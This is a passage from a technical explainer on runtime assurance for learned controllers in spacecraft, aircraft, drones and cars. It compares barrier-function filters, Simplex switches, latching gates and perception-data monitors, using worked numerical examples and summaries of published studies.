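With α = 1, this becomes −3(1 + u) + 1.75 ≥ 0, so u must be at most −0.42. The filter changes the commanded +0.5 to −0.42, so the spacecraft starts braking gently, while a Simplex gate would still let it accelerate. The filter would pass a command of −0.8 unchanged.

The choice of α determines how early the filter acts:

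| α | Highest command allowed | What happens to +0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.71 | becomes −0.71 |
| 1 | −0.42 | becomes −0.42 |
| 2 | +0.17 | becomes +0.17 |
| 4 | +1 (the thruster limit) | passes unchanged |

The smaller α is, the earlier and more gently the filter intervenes. These filters are usually described as "minimally invasive", which is true only in the sense that they make the smallest change that satisfies the barrier condition. The condition itself may be stricter than safety requires at that moment. For this reason, both filters were slightly more cautious than the two Simplex gates in Hobbs and colleagues' simulations of the spacecraft.

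A command to a machine with several actuators contains several numbers, and the filter minimises the sum of the squared changes to them. If the command enters the equation of motion linearly, the barrier condition is also linear in the command, so the computer solves a quadratic program, a standard type of optimisation problem, in every cycle.

The filter can also account for disturbances. Suppose unmodelled forces can change the spacecraft's acceleration by up to 0.1 in either direction. Only 0.9 of braking is then guaranteed, which reduces h to 1.8 × 2 − 2.25 = 1.35. If the filter also assumes the worst push, it allows a commanded acceleration of at most −0.55. When the possible disturbances form a shape with flat sides and corners, the filter only has to check the corners.

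An explicit filter has a formula for the safe set, so it needs no recovery function to compute its command. An implicit filter simulates a recovery and applies a barrier condition to each sampled point on the path, and another condition to keep the end of the path in the backup set. It must also calculate how a small change in the current state would shift every later point, so the recovery function must be smooth.

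### When no command passes the filter

The filter's guarantee requires that satisfying the barrier condition keeps the machine in the safe set, and that every state in that set has an admissible command that satisfies the condition. The spacecraft's filter meets the second requirement because full braking makes the first term of the condition zero, and αh is never negative inside the set.

The filter can fail outside the set. If an unexpected push raises the spacecraft's speed to 2.1 at a distance of 2 units, h becomes −0.41 and the filter with α = 1 needs a command of −1.1. The thrusters cannot produce that command, so the filter's optimization problem has no solution.

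A badly chosen condition can fail even when the machine is safe. Suppose the engineers start from the rule "do not pass the object", φ = −x₁, without working out the safe set. The rate of change of φ is −x₂, which does not contain the command, so the ordinary barrier condition has nothing to adjust. A high-order barrier function gets round this by applying the condition a second time, to the left-hand side of the first condition. With both multipliers set to 1, the result is

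u ≤ −x₁ − 2x₂

At a distance of 2 and a speed of 1.6, u must be at most −1.2, which the thrusters again cannot produce, even though the spacecraft could stop in 1.28 units. The derivation leads to this impossible requirement because it ignored the thrusters' limits.

*Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) compared a new method with two baselines, a barrier filter and a Simplex switch. The filter reduced safety violations but performed worse than Simplex, and its optimization problem often had no solution near the safety boundary. The paper did not try further tuning, which might have helped, so the result is better evidence of how much effort a filter takes than of how well it can perform.

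Hobbs and colleagues recommend a backup controller for when the optimization program has no solution. In theory, an explicit filter may not need a recovery function, but a machine whose safety depends on the filter should have one.

### Designing the recovery

Ground vehicles and rotor drones can usually recover by stopping, but a fixed-wing aircraft needs room to circle. At 30 metres per second and 30 degrees of bank, the circle is about 320 metres across, and the aircraft also needs clear space to enter it.

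Switching off is a common fallback for factory equipment, but an aircraft needs control all the way to the ground. A rotor drone that loses its motors at 30 metres falls for about 2.5 seconds and hits the ground at 24 metres per second. An aeroplane can glide without its engine, but something still has to steer it. Ending the flight is acceptable only where the ground is clear, as in the German cargo project.

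A spacecraft can safely turn off its thrusters only on certain paths. The AFRL-funded study *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* (Dunlap, Hibbard and colleagues, 2021) uses ellipses around the target that a spacecraft can follow without thrust as "parking orbits". In the orbit studied, a spacecraft one kilometre ahead of the target stays on one of these ellipses if it moves directly away from the Earth at 0.51 metres per second. An extra 0.1 metres per second along the orbit would make it drift about 1.8 kilometres every orbit. The recovery function therefore steers the spacecraft to the nearest point on a suitable ellipse and then keeps it on that ellipse.

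The recovery itself must also not cause harm. The requirements for Auto GCAS, the F-16's ground-collision avoidance system, prohibit manoeuvres that make the aircraft uncontrollable and require that the pilot be able to interrupt the recovery. The F-16 version always rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g. Hobbs and colleagues argue that engineers can verify such a fixed manoeuvre in advance and that pilots trust it because it matches their training.

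Some recovery functions only get the machine out of danger. Others, which Hobbs and colleagues call reversionary controllers, also take over the remaining tasks, usually with lower performance. If a delivery drone hovers when its network fails, someone or something has to decide what happens next. Switching to a simple waypoint controller lets the drone fly home, but engineers then have to verify that controller for the whole trip.

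### Giving control back

An unlatched gate returns control as soon as the monitor's condition clears. A latched gate keeps the recovery function in control until a separate release condition is met, such as a fixed time passing, the machine reaching a particular state or an operator giving approval. Auto GCAS holds its manoeuvre until the aircraft is clear of the terrain.

Unlatched gates can switch back and forth rapidly, which engineers call chattering. Suppose a drone has a speed limit of 10 metres per second, its network always accelerates at 2 metres per second squared, and its recovery function brakes at the same rate. If the gate checks ten times a second, the network pushes the drone to the limit, the recovery function slows it for a tenth of a second, and the network regains control. This cycle can repeat five times a second.

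Hysteresis reduces the switching by using different limits for taking and returning control. If the recovery function keeps control until the speed drops to 9 metres per second, one cycle takes a second, but the network still pushes the drone back to the limit each time. A gate can also blend the two commands near the boundary, but *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes blending as hard to verify because control passes continuously between the controllers.

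The condition for returning control to the learned controller has to account for what that controller may do next. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) uses the stability of the trusted controller to decide when that controller must take over, and derives a separate strategy for switching back safely.

Dunlap and colleagues combine unlatched and latched gates in one scheme for a spacecraft. Plan A is the main controller, and Plan B is an unlatched gate that corrects it as often as necessary. If Plan B is not enough, a fault undermines it, or an operator wants time to investigate, Plan C takes the spacecraft to a parking orbit and stays latched. Plan D prevents the loss of the spacecraft, for example by pointing its solar panels at the Sun and its antenna at the Earth. The mission can therefore continue through frequent small corrections, but after a serious fault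 the latch prevents a suspect controller from regaining control a second later.

### Checking each recovery during operation

Classic Simplex requires a proof that the recovery function works from every state in which it may take over. Such a proof is difficult if the function is an optimiser or a neural network. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces the proof with checks during operation.

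In each cycle, the advanced controller proposes one command, and the recovery controller adds a sequence of commands that should keep the machine safe afterwards. A trusted decision module simulates the combined sequence and accepts it only if the machine stays safe throughout and can repeat the last command forever. If the module accepts the sequence, it sends the first command and stores the rest. If it rejects the sequence, or the check takes too long, it continues with the sequence it stored before.

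The safety proof is by induction. The machine starts with a stored sequence that is permanently safe, and the module replaces it only with another permanently safe sequence. Bad commands from either controller can therefore only make the machine use its stored sequence, and the advanced controller gets control back once a new sequence passes the check. The proof assumes that the simulation is accurate and that the test for permanent safety is correct.

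#### Robots crossing a circle

In the first case study, simulated robots start on a circle of radius 10 and must cross to the opposite side while staying at least 1.7 units apart. Both controllers use model-predictive control, which repeatedly plans several steps ahead by solving an optimisation problem. Mehmood and colleagues limited the number of iterations in some runs so that the controllers would make mistakes.

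With seven robots, the recovery controller proposed paths that crossed at step 11. The module rejected them and followed the stored sequence, which kept the robots apart. With twelve robots, it rejected the proposed commands 10 times, and all the robots still reached their targets. The smallest separation was 1.724. When the researchers added sensor errors or disturbances to the seven-robot case, the module had to calculate sets of possible positions, which took about 2 milliseconds or less on a laptop.

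This study's test for permanent safety can miss a collision. It requires that the straight paths the robots would follow after the last command do not cross. Suppose one robot is moving at a speed of 2, and another is 10 units ahead and one unit to the side, moving in the same direction at a speed of 1. Their paths never cross, but the faster robot passes the slower one at a distance of 1, which the study counts as a collision. Robots that spread out from the centre of a circle are unlikely to end up like this, but a general version of the test should calculate how close the robots will get to each other.

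#### F-16s on crossing courses

The second study simulates F-16s that start evenly spaced on a circle and fly towards its centre. The advanced controller steers each aircraft straight across. The recovery controller uses neural networks that compress the large decision table of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Engineers had mostly analysed the system for two aircraft, so Mehmood and colleagues had good reason not to trust it with more. They required the aircraft to stay at least 1,500 feet apart.

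| Aircraft | Smallest separation with the networks alone | Smallest separation with Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 15 | two aircraft collided | 1,500.5 ft |

Performance improved in the four-aircraft case because the networks alone sent the aircraft on much larger detours than necessary. With fifteen aircraft, the group flew in a roundabout-like pattern that nobody had programmed.

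The computing time is less reassuring. The simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft. The fifteen aircraft start almost a minute from the centre, and simulating one minute for all of them takes about 16 seconds if a computer handles them one at a time, or just over one second if it handles them in parallel. The controllers made a decision every two seconds. If the check were late, the module would take over from the advanced controller and use its stored plan, so the delay would not cause a collision. The separation of 1,500.5 feet leaves no room for errors in measured position unless engineers build them into the required distance.

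According to its published record, an extended version of *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2022) also blends the two controllers' commands in groups of vehicles to reduce the performance lost when the module intervenes.

### Accepting or rejecting within a risk limit

The methods so far assume firm limits on disturbances. *Safe-visor Architecture for Sandboxing (AI-based) Unverified Controllers in Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021) instead presents a design that limits the probability of a violation in systems with random behaviour. A supervisor accepts or rejects each command from an unverified controller, such as a neural network. If it rejects a command, a safety advisor supplies another one.

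In *Sandboxing Controllers for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021), the advisor only minimises the probability of reaching an unsafe state within a finite time and does not pursue the mission. Engineers set the highest probability of a violation they will tolerate. As a simplified example, suppose the limit is 1 percent and the advisor would take over after the next command. The supervisor could accept a command that leaves the risk at 0.4 percent and reject one that raises it to 2 percent. The method works with any controller whose commands all lie in the set the supervisor can handle, and a clamp in front of the supervisor can ensure this.

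*Sandboxing (AI-based) Unverified Controllers in Stochastic Games* (2022) extends the design to systems with an opponent, which can represent a hostile disturbance. It calculates the guarantee on a simplified finite-state model and bounds that model's difference from the original. The design worked in simulation and on a physical quadrotor test-bed, and a related paper applied it to a quadrotor with a neural-network controller.

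A higher limit on the probability of a violation gives the network more freedom, so engineers can use this one number to trade safety against performance. They have to choose it with the system's whole life in mind, because violations add up. A limit of 1 percent per flight allows up to ten expected violations in a thousand flights, which may suit a laboratory but is far looser than regulators allow for an airliner.

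### A common library for four methods

Writing these gates by hand is laborious and error-prone, especially calculating the derivatives in an implicit filter. Ravaioli, Dunlap and Hobbs (2022), in *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation*, present AFRL's Safe Autonomy Run Time Assurance Framework, a public Python library with explicit and implicit versions of both Simplex and ASIF. It uses Google's JAX software to calculate the derivatives automatically. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (2025), which describes the AFRL programme behind the library, explains that AFRL built it because hand-written gates are hard to scale and to move between systems.

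Dunlap and colleagues had already compared the same four types on a simulated docking. The spacecraft started almost 10 kilometres from its target, and its speed limit fell as it approached. The main controller did not take the limits into account. The table lists what the engineer must supply to the library for each type and the type's average computing time in that study, relative to the fastest.

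| Method | Form of the safety rule | Recovery function | Model of motion | Relative time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit Simplex | formula for the safe set | required | predicts the next state | 1.00 |
| Explicit ASIF | formula for the safe set, plus α | not required | gives rates of change | 3.25 |
| Implicit Simplex | formula for the constraint set | required | predicts the whole recovery | 11.31 |
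| Implicit ASIF | formula for the constraint set, plus α | required, and smooth | both | 13.33 |

Simulating the recovery takes much more computation than optimising the command, so if a gate already runs an implicit check, changing it from a switch to a filter adds only about 18 percent. These figures are for recoveries simulated over five seconds, and a longer horizon would take more computation.

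All four methods kept the spacecraft within its limits, but the implicit switch chattered. The explicit switch did not, because its recovery command held the spacecraft exactly at the limit instead of pushing it back inside.

The library can also connect several gates in series, with the most important last. If a fence gate comes before a collision gate, the collision gate may send the machine across the fence, so the order affects safety. The library does not prove that a formula describes a valid safe set. Ravaioli and colleagues rely on proofs from earlier papers for the explicit filter in their example, in which several spacecraft inspect another.

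### How much switching and filtering interfere

A filter can leave the main controller less freedom than a switch does, even though filters change commands gradually. Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, found this in simulations of one filter and two switches that all used the same recovery function. The filter was Backup CBF, a form of implicit ASIF. One switch, Model Predictive Shielding, simulates one cycle under the main controller followed by the recovery, and switches if that path is unsafe. The other, gatekeeper, tries many switching times and looks for the longest period the main controller can continue before a safe recovery.

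In one test, a robot had to get through a corridor while a faster obstacle, as wide as the corridor, repeatedly passed through. The recovery function moved the robot into a side pocket. In the other, a car drove along a clear motorway lane, and recovery meant changing to an empty lane beyond a moving vehicle.

| | Backup CBF | Model Predictive Shielding | gatekeeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor: time with the main controller's command unchanged | 28.8% | 55.3% | 87.5% |
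| Corridor: goal reached | no | no | yes |
| Corridor: computing time | 10.33 ms | 1.31 ms | 10.86 ms (1.30 ms in parallel) |
| Motorway: time with the main controller's command unchanged | 60.8% | 67.5% | 100% |
| Motorway: computing time | 27.90 ms | 2.64 ms | 3.63 ms (2.97 ms in parallel) |

The filter and the simpler switch kept sending the robot back to the pocket, so it never reached the goal. On the motorway, they started lane changes even though the car's own lane was clear. Both test safety by checking whether a recovery would work now or almost at once. The main controller's path may be safe even when the recovery is temporarily blocked, and gatekeeper can detect this because it also checks later recoveries. Any state that passes Model Predictive Shielding also passes gatekeeper, because the switching times gatekeeper tests include the single one that Model Predictive Shielding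 tests.

That freedom is risky when the main controller is a learned component. gatekeeper may let the controller continue from a state with no immediate recovery because it has simulated what the controller will do. If the network then crashes or behaves differently than simulated, the recovery function may not be able to save the machine. In the corridor, the method also had to predict the obstacle's motion for up to 22 seconds. The gate could reduce its dependence on the network by storing the simulated commands, as Black-Box Simplex does, but it would still depend on the obstacle prediction.

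The percentages have other limits. They are averages over five runs per test, the main controllers were conventional, and Dimitra Panagou, one of the authors, helped to develop gatekeeper. They also measure how often a method changed a command but not by how much, which disadvantages a filter that makes many small corrections. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) instead measures the effect on the task. For simulated race tracks, it reports the share of 100 runs without a collision and the average number of gates along the track that a vehicle passes in the safe runs. If a method brakes too early, the vehicle passes fewer gates even if it never crashes.

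Researchers also disagree about how smooth filters are. Hobbs and colleagues write that filtering eliminates chattering. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* lists chattering and the computation needed for optimisation as problems of barrier filters, and favours Simplex for time-sensitive systems with little computing power. Hobbs and colleagues' claim holds when the optimisation program has a solution and the model is good, so engineers should test for chattering with real delays and sensor noise.

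### Matching the method to the machine

For a single action that is safe to withhold, such as releasing a parcel or opening a valve, the gate only needs to reject the command. Almost every design should clamp commands, but only to protect the actuators.

An explicit Simplex switch suits a machine with a slow computer, a simple safe set and a manoeuvre that engineers can verify in advance. If the safe set is too complex for a formula, the gate can simulate the manoeuvre instead, as Auto GCAS does. A latched gate is better where repeated interventions would be dangerous or confusing, or where the first intervention suggests the controller has failed.

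Filtering is more attractive when a machine works close to its limits for long periods and sudden changes are harmful, as with a robot arm beside a person or a car keeping its lane. Dunlap and colleagues recommend it for physical tests and operational use if the computer is fast enough, partly because it handles several constraints at once better than a switch does. Filtering needs a good model of how commands affect the machine, and a recovery function for when the optimization program has no solution.

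Black-Box Simplex is worth the extra computation when the only good recovery planner cannot be proved correct, as in dense traffic. Safe-visor fits systems whose disturbances have known probabilities but no useful upper limit, if the operator and the regulator can agree on a tolerable risk.

The simpler designs are also easier to certify. An assessor can examine a switch and a fixed manoeuvre separately, whereas a filter also requires evidence that the optimiser finds a solution in time and that α suits the real machine. The first edition of the ASTM standard built on Simplex, and according to Hobbs and colleagues, the second leaves room for filters.

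## Checking the data the monitor relies on

A gate that checks commands against the machine's state is only as reliable as its estimate of that state. On many machines, the estimate comes from a learned perception component, a neural network that turns camera or lidar data into positions and distances (lidar measures distance with laser pulses).

In the earlier braking example, a car travelling at 20 metres per second with a reaction time of 0.2 seconds needed 46.5 metres to stop. If the perception network estimates that an obstacle is 50 metres ahead, the monitor lets the learned controller continue. But if that estimate is 4 metres too high, the obstacle is only 46 metres away and the car may already be unable to stop in time. If the error persists, the monitor triggers when the estimate falls to 46.5 metres, at which point the obstacle is actually 42.5 metres away. In the worst case, the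 car then hits it at 6.3 metres per second (about 23 kilometres per hour), even though the monitor, the gate and the brakes all worked as designed. If the network misses the obstacle, the monitor never triggers.

### Assured and unassured data

The draft ASTM standard that Nagarajan and colleagues describe divides data into assured and unassured. The trusted monitor, gate and recovery function may use assured data directly, but they may use unassured data only after the input manager has conditioned it or checked it for consistency. The input manager, also a trusted function, takes in both kinds of data, validates and compares them, and outputs only assured data. It doesn't change the complex function's output. Designers may build its checks into the other trusted parts instead of making it a separate part.

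A perception network's output is unassured even if its camera is certified. The input manager can reject a negative distance or one beyond the camera's range, but an estimate of 50 metres to an obstacle is plausible even if it is wrong by 4 metres. To detect that error, the manager must compare the estimate with other information.

### Independent measurements and the Collins taxiing demonstration

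The most direct comparison is with a simpler sensor that measures the same quantity. A radar reading of 46 metres would expose the car's error. But Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) note in *TRIM* that fitting production vehicles with extra sensors purely for monitoring is not always cost-effective. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* that complex vision tasks may have no straightforward alternative to a deep network. A radar can measure the distance to an object, for example, but may not show whether it is a pedestrian or a signpost.

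Simpler alternatives exist for taxiing, which the avionics company Collins Aerospace chose for a demonstration. Cofer (2020) presents it in the slides *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*. A neural network uses camera images to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline of the runway or taxiway, and this estimate guides the steering. The runtime assurance system has to keep the aircraft on the pavement without stopping it unnecessarily, since an aircraft stopped on a runway obstructs others. According to Assured Autonomy, a website covering the project, the demonstration used Boeing's Deep Taxi platform, and the US defence research agency DARPA partly funded the work.

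Three monitors estimate the same distance by conventional methods:

| Monitor | Method | Use |
|---|---|---|
| GPS | adds up the measured velocity over time | preferred |
| Computer vision | finds the centreline from edges and patterns in the image | when GPS is unavailable or less accurate; also corrects the GPS monitor's position |
| Inertial | adds up the measured acceleration over time | when neither of the others is available; starts from the best earlier estimate |

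A monitor selector continually picks the estimate with the highest confidence. The confidence ranking reflects how errors grow over time. In one minute, a constant velocity error of 5 centimetres per second produces a position error of 3 metres, while a constant acceleration error of 1 centimetre per second squared produces one of 18 metres. The inertial monitor can therefore bridge only short gaps.

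The selected estimate goes to a contingency manager, which orders the aircraft to continue normally, slow down or halt. It bases the order on the aircraft's current position and on a prediction of where the aircraft would stop if it braked. An aircraft taxiing at 5 metres per second, heading 10 degrees away from the centreline and braking at 2 metres per second squared, will move another 1.1 metres sideways before it stops. At half the speed, it will move only 0.27 metres. Slowing down therefore leaves more room for error and allows time for the network to improve its estimate and for the monitors' confidence to increase.

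Collins tested the design with networks it had deliberately trained badly. One network, trained only on morning images, had to taxi the aircraft at four in the afternoon, and another, trained only on afternoon images, had to taxi it at noon. Cofer reports that the monitors intervened to keep the aircraft safe in both cases, and that in the noon run they slowed or stopped it based on the predicted deviation. The slides give no figures for how far the aircraft strayed or how often it stopped unnecessarily. The demonstration shows that the design can keep the aircraft safe despite a defect its designers chose, but not how often it would fail or interfere in service.

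The engineers generated the selector and the contingency manager from formal specifications and proved the software correct. The proofs cover the decisions but not the estimates they are based on. If the GPS monitor reports a wrong position with high confidence, the selector will follow its specification and choose that estimate. The vision monitor may also fail together with the network if both use the same camera, and the safety argument has to address this.

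### Checking whether the estimates fit together

When no second sensor is available, engineers can check whether a network's outputs are consistent with each other and with known facts. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) does this by adapting a satellite navigation method called receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM). In RAIM, a receiver that picks up more satellites than it needs can use the extra signals to detect a faulty one.

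In their system, a network finds the four corners of a runway in a camera image. For each coordinate of each corner, it also outputs a standard deviation σ, which expresses how uncertain it is. The software knows the real runway's dimensions and calculates the aircraft position and orientation that best fit the four corners. It then calculates where the corners should appear from there. The difference between the network's coordinate and the calculated one is the residual r. Leaving out a correction for the camera's geometry, the test statistic is

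S = Σ (r / σ)²

Four corners provide eight coordinates, and the aircraft's position and orientation have six unknowns, which leaves two degrees of freedom for checking. If the network's errors are normally distributed with the standard deviations it predicts, S follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom, and the probability that it exceeds a threshold s is e^(−s/2). A threshold of 13.8 therefore gives one false alarm per thousand images.

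In one example, the network placed the far end of the runway 184 metres too close. No aircraft position fits both this misplaced far end and the correct near end, so S becomes large and the software rejects the image's estimates. Valentin and colleagues then added an error of this size to the calculation for all their validation images. The resulting values of S were clearly separate from the normal ones.

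The algorithm printed in the paper contains an error. It rejects the estimates if the chi-squared probability density for S is above a threshold. But the density is highest when the residuals are small, so an engineer who copied the algorithm would reject good estimates and accept bad ones. The comparison would be correct using the cumulative probability, which rises with S.

The check also depends on the σ that the network predicts. Valentin and colleagues found the network slightly overconfident and suggest increasing σ by about 20 percent for safety-critical use. If the true errors are 20 percent larger than predicted and engineers leave σ unchanged, a threshold of 13.8 gives about eight false alarms per thousand images instead of one. At 30 images a second, that is about one false alarm every four seconds. If σ is too large, the check misses real faults. On unfamiliar images, the network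 may be severely wrong and still predict a small σ, but the geometric check can catch many of these cases because wrong corners rarely fit a real runway.

The check can miss an error when the network shifts all four corners in the same direction, because the shifted corners may perfectly match a slightly different aircraft orientation. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that the check gets weaker as the errors become more correlated, and that it cannot detect the fault at all when they are perfectly correlated. The method also requires an object of known shape, so it can be used for runways but not for pedestrians.

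#### Comparing successive estimates

A monitor can also check whether perception data is consistent over time, since objects do not normally vanish. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) describes a monitor called FAME that tracks the objects a perception network reports. In one test, a pedestrian at close range disappeared from the network's output without leaving the monitored area, and FAME raised an alarm. FAME detected 29 of 31 silent failures, which are failures the perception system itself did not signal, and raised no false alarms in 100 scenarios with normal driving conditions.

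The samples are small, so the error rates are uncertain. The paper's upper bound on the false-alarm rate, at 95 percent confidence, is 3.6 percent, or about one false alarm in every 28 scenarios. The same method applied to the two missed failures gives an upper bound of about 21 percent on the miss rate.

This kind of monitor can detect that an object has disappeared, but not that the network never detected it. It may also miss a constant error. If the network always places the obstacle 4 metres too far away, the estimated distance still shrinks at exactly the car's speed, so it looks consistent. If the network instead overestimates every distance by 8.7 percent, which is also 4 metres at this range, the obstacle appears to approach at 21.7 metres per second while the wheel sensors measure 20. A monitor with an accurate speed measurement could detect that difference.

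### Recognising conditions the network cannot handle

A monitor can test whether the network is likely to produce a good estimate, instead of testing the estimate itself. Dario and colleagues sort such monitors by what they detect. Operational design domain (ODD) monitors check whether the system is working in the conditions its engineers specified, such as a range of weather or light. Out-of-distribution (OOD) monitors look for inputs unlike the training data. Out-of-model-scope (OMS) monitors look for inputs on which this particular network will be wrong.

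A network may handle an unfamiliar image well and fail on an ordinary one. An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector that flags a runway with unusual markings may therefore interrupt a landing the network could have managed. It may also pass a familiar-looking image in which the network misplaces a corner of the runway. Dario and colleagues cite earlier work that found OOD detection to be, at best, a rough proxy for the network's errors.

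Slides from Vanderbilt University outline inductive conformal anomaly detection, a way to detect unfamiliar inputs. It can use an autoencoder, a model that learns to compress and rebuild images. Because an autoencoder tends to rebuild unfamiliar images badly, the difference between the original and the rebuilt image can serve as a score. Engineers calibrate the score on familiar images kept out of training. If only 5 of 1,000 calibration images score at least as high as a new image, a score that high should occur about once in 200 images under familiar conditions, and the monitor can treat it as a warning. This calibration limits false alarms under familiar conditions, but not how often the network is wrong without a warning.

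#### R2U2 and SYSAI

A monitor for specified conditions can often use simple, trustworthy data such as the time of day, but engineers first have to find out which conditions matter. *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components* (He, Schumann and Yu, 2022) combines two tools. SYSAI looks for these conditions before deployment by running the system in a simulator, building a statistical model of when it fails, and choosing further tests close to the boundary between success and failure. R2U2 then uses the results to monitor the system in operation and control the switch to a fallback.

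They applied the tools to a simulated aircraft that also uses a neural network's estimate of the centreline to taxi. A run counted as a success if the aircraft stayed within 40 feet of the line. The success rate was satisfactory only between about 9 a.m. and 1 p.m. and dropped sharply outside those hours. Images from early in the day were darker than those in the training set, and in the mid-afternoon the aircraft's own shadow appeared in the images. R2U2 can check for such conditions using a clock and image brightness measurements, without judging whether the network's estimate is right.

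R2U2 can also check timing rules written in temporal logic. One rule allows an out-of-range heading estimate for less than two seconds, because the steering controller can absorb short errors. Another raises an alarm if a heading error above 10 degrees lasts longer than ten seconds. Waiting reduces nuisance activations but increases reaction time. At the study's speed limit of 5 metres per second, an aircraft 10 degrees off course moves about 28 feet sideways in ten seconds, which is most of the 40 feet available. In the study, the heading came from the network itself, so the rule would also miss a turn that the network failed to detect. According to He and colleagues, a more realistic study would add signals such as GPS and runway maps.

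Analysis before deployment can show which dirt on the camera lens is dangerous. In the SYSAI analysis, a dark spot was harmless in many parts of the image but dangerous near the horizon and near the front wheel. The monitor uses a conventional algorithm to find blocked areas, compares them with SYSAI's map of risky regions, and checks that the blockage persists. A monitor that reacted to every spot of a certain size would cause many false alarms. But the map depends on how the trained network processes the image, so engineers have to repeat the analysis after retraining. They therefore lose some of the freedom that runtime assurance normally gives them to change the network without changing the safety case.

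R2U2 can also use Bayesian reasoning to calculate how likely a fault is from several uncertain signs. A dim image, a partly blocked lens and a sudden jump in the estimate might each be harmless, but together they could justify a switch. He and colleagues included this ability in the architecture but used only true-or-false conditions in the case study.

He and Schumann (2023), in *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, let the monitor choose between two networks, one that performed better overall and one that was less sensitive to dirt. The monitor switches to the second when dirt covers a part of the image that is critical for the first, and to a trusted fallback when neither network is suitable. They argue that the monitor provides an assured result that the selected network performs safely, even though the network is unassured.

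That claim is too strong for the evidence. The monitor can reliably establish that present conditions match those in which the network did well in simulation, but this is only statistical evidence that the network will do well again. Each simulated run takes about three minutes, so one simulator can complete about 480 a day. If none failed, testers could say with 95 percent confidence only that the failure rate was below about 0.6 percent per run.

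### Whether a learned monitor can guard a learned component

Conventional checks may not be possible when a network has to recognise pedestrians or cyclists. In that case, engineers can train a second network to predict the first one's mistakes, but recent measurements by Yatbaz and colleagues show that this is difficult.

Their monitor, TRIM, checks a network that detects road users in lidar data. It uses statistics on the detector's internal activity over four successive frames, which cover 1.5 seconds, to estimate whether the detector has missed something. The researchers counted a frame as an error if the detector missed at least one road user within 50 metres ahead and 5.5 metres to either side. A detection more than 3 metres from the true position also counted as a miss. Of the 6,019 test frames, 918 contained an error.

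The monitor's threshold determines how many errors it catches and how many false alarms it raises. The last two columns follow from the reported rates and the number of test frames:

| Errors caught | False-alarm rate in error-free frames | False alarms in the test set | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 23.9% | about 1,220 | 27% |
| 80% | 50.2% | about 2,560 | 22% |
| 90% | 64.2% | about 3,270 | 20% |
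| 95% | 75.9% | about 3,870 | 18% |

About 15 percent of all frames contain an error. When the monitor is set to catch 95 percent of errors, an alarm raises the probability that a frame contains one to only 18 percent. A system could use Bayesian reasoning to combine several such monitors, but eight independent ones would all have to raise an alarm before an error became more likely than not.

Using several frames reduced false alarms. A comparable monitor that used only one frame had a false-alarm rate of 81.8 percent at the same setting. The detector's own confidence distinguished frames with errors from frames without them less accurately than chance. Yatbaz and colleagues suggest this is because frames with errors tend to contain more objects, at least one of which the detector recognises with high confidence.

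These results come from a deliberately lightweight monitor, which the researchers present as an additional signal, not a standalone safety mechanism. Many of the missed objects may also have been irrelevant to the car's next action. A larger monitor trained only on dangerous misses might do better. But *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) points out that a detector's internal signals may look normal even when it misses a person, which limits any monitor that relies on them. Its method adds knowledge from a foundation model, a large network trained on broad data for many purposes, and looks for a mismatch with the detector's representation of the scene. A separate model may not make the same mistakes as the detector, but engineers cannot verify either model by conventional means.

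A learned monitor is a complex function in the ASTM sense, so it cannot replace the trusted monitor. Engineers can still use one safely if it can take control away from the learned component but cannot keep that component in control. Provided that the recovery function is safe whenever it takes over, an unnecessary intervention then reduces performance, and a missed error leaves the machine no worse protected than it would be without the learned monitor.

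Returning control to the network is riskier. The Collins design has a fourth monitor, which checks whether the network's input resembles its training data and helps the aircraft recover from a temporary slowdown or halt. If this monitor is wrong, it may put an unreliable network back in charge, so the other monitors have to keep working after the aircraft resumes moving. Cofer also asks, more generally, whether engineers can always define monitors and fallbacks that are easier to verify than the learned component. They can define several for following a centreline, but may not be able to define any for interpreting an arbitrary street scene.

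### Allowing for errors in the safe set

If engineers cannot remove an error but can limit its size, the monitor can allow for it. Let x̂ be the estimated state and E(x̂) the set of all true states that the estimate could represent. The learned controller may continue only if

X_A(x, T) ⊂ X_B for every x in E(x̂)

The monitor therefore applies the reaction-time rule to every state the machine might be in. If the car's distance estimate can be wrong by up to 4 metres, the monitor must trigger at an estimated 50.5 metres instead of 46.5. It would have intervened just before the estimate fell to 50 metres, while the car still had the 46.5 metres it needs to stop.

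An error in speed can have as large an effect. If the true speed may be 1 metre per second higher than the estimate, the car could need 50.9 metres to stop. To allow for both errors, the monitor has to trigger at 54.9 metres, even when the estimates are exact. Error limits that vary with the situation reduce these early interventions. For example, a camera might be accurate to 1 metre at close range and only to 4 metres further away.

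The guarantee holds only while the error stays within the limit. For a neural network, the limit usually comes from test data. If it covers 95 percent of errors, one estimate in twenty falls outside it, which at ten estimates a second is one every two seconds on average. A limit based on clear-weather data may also fail in fog. And if the network misses an object completely, the monitor has no distance estimate to add a margin to. The monitor can guard against missed objects only by treating the road as blocked until trusted data show that it is clear.

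### Authority that depends on stated assumptions

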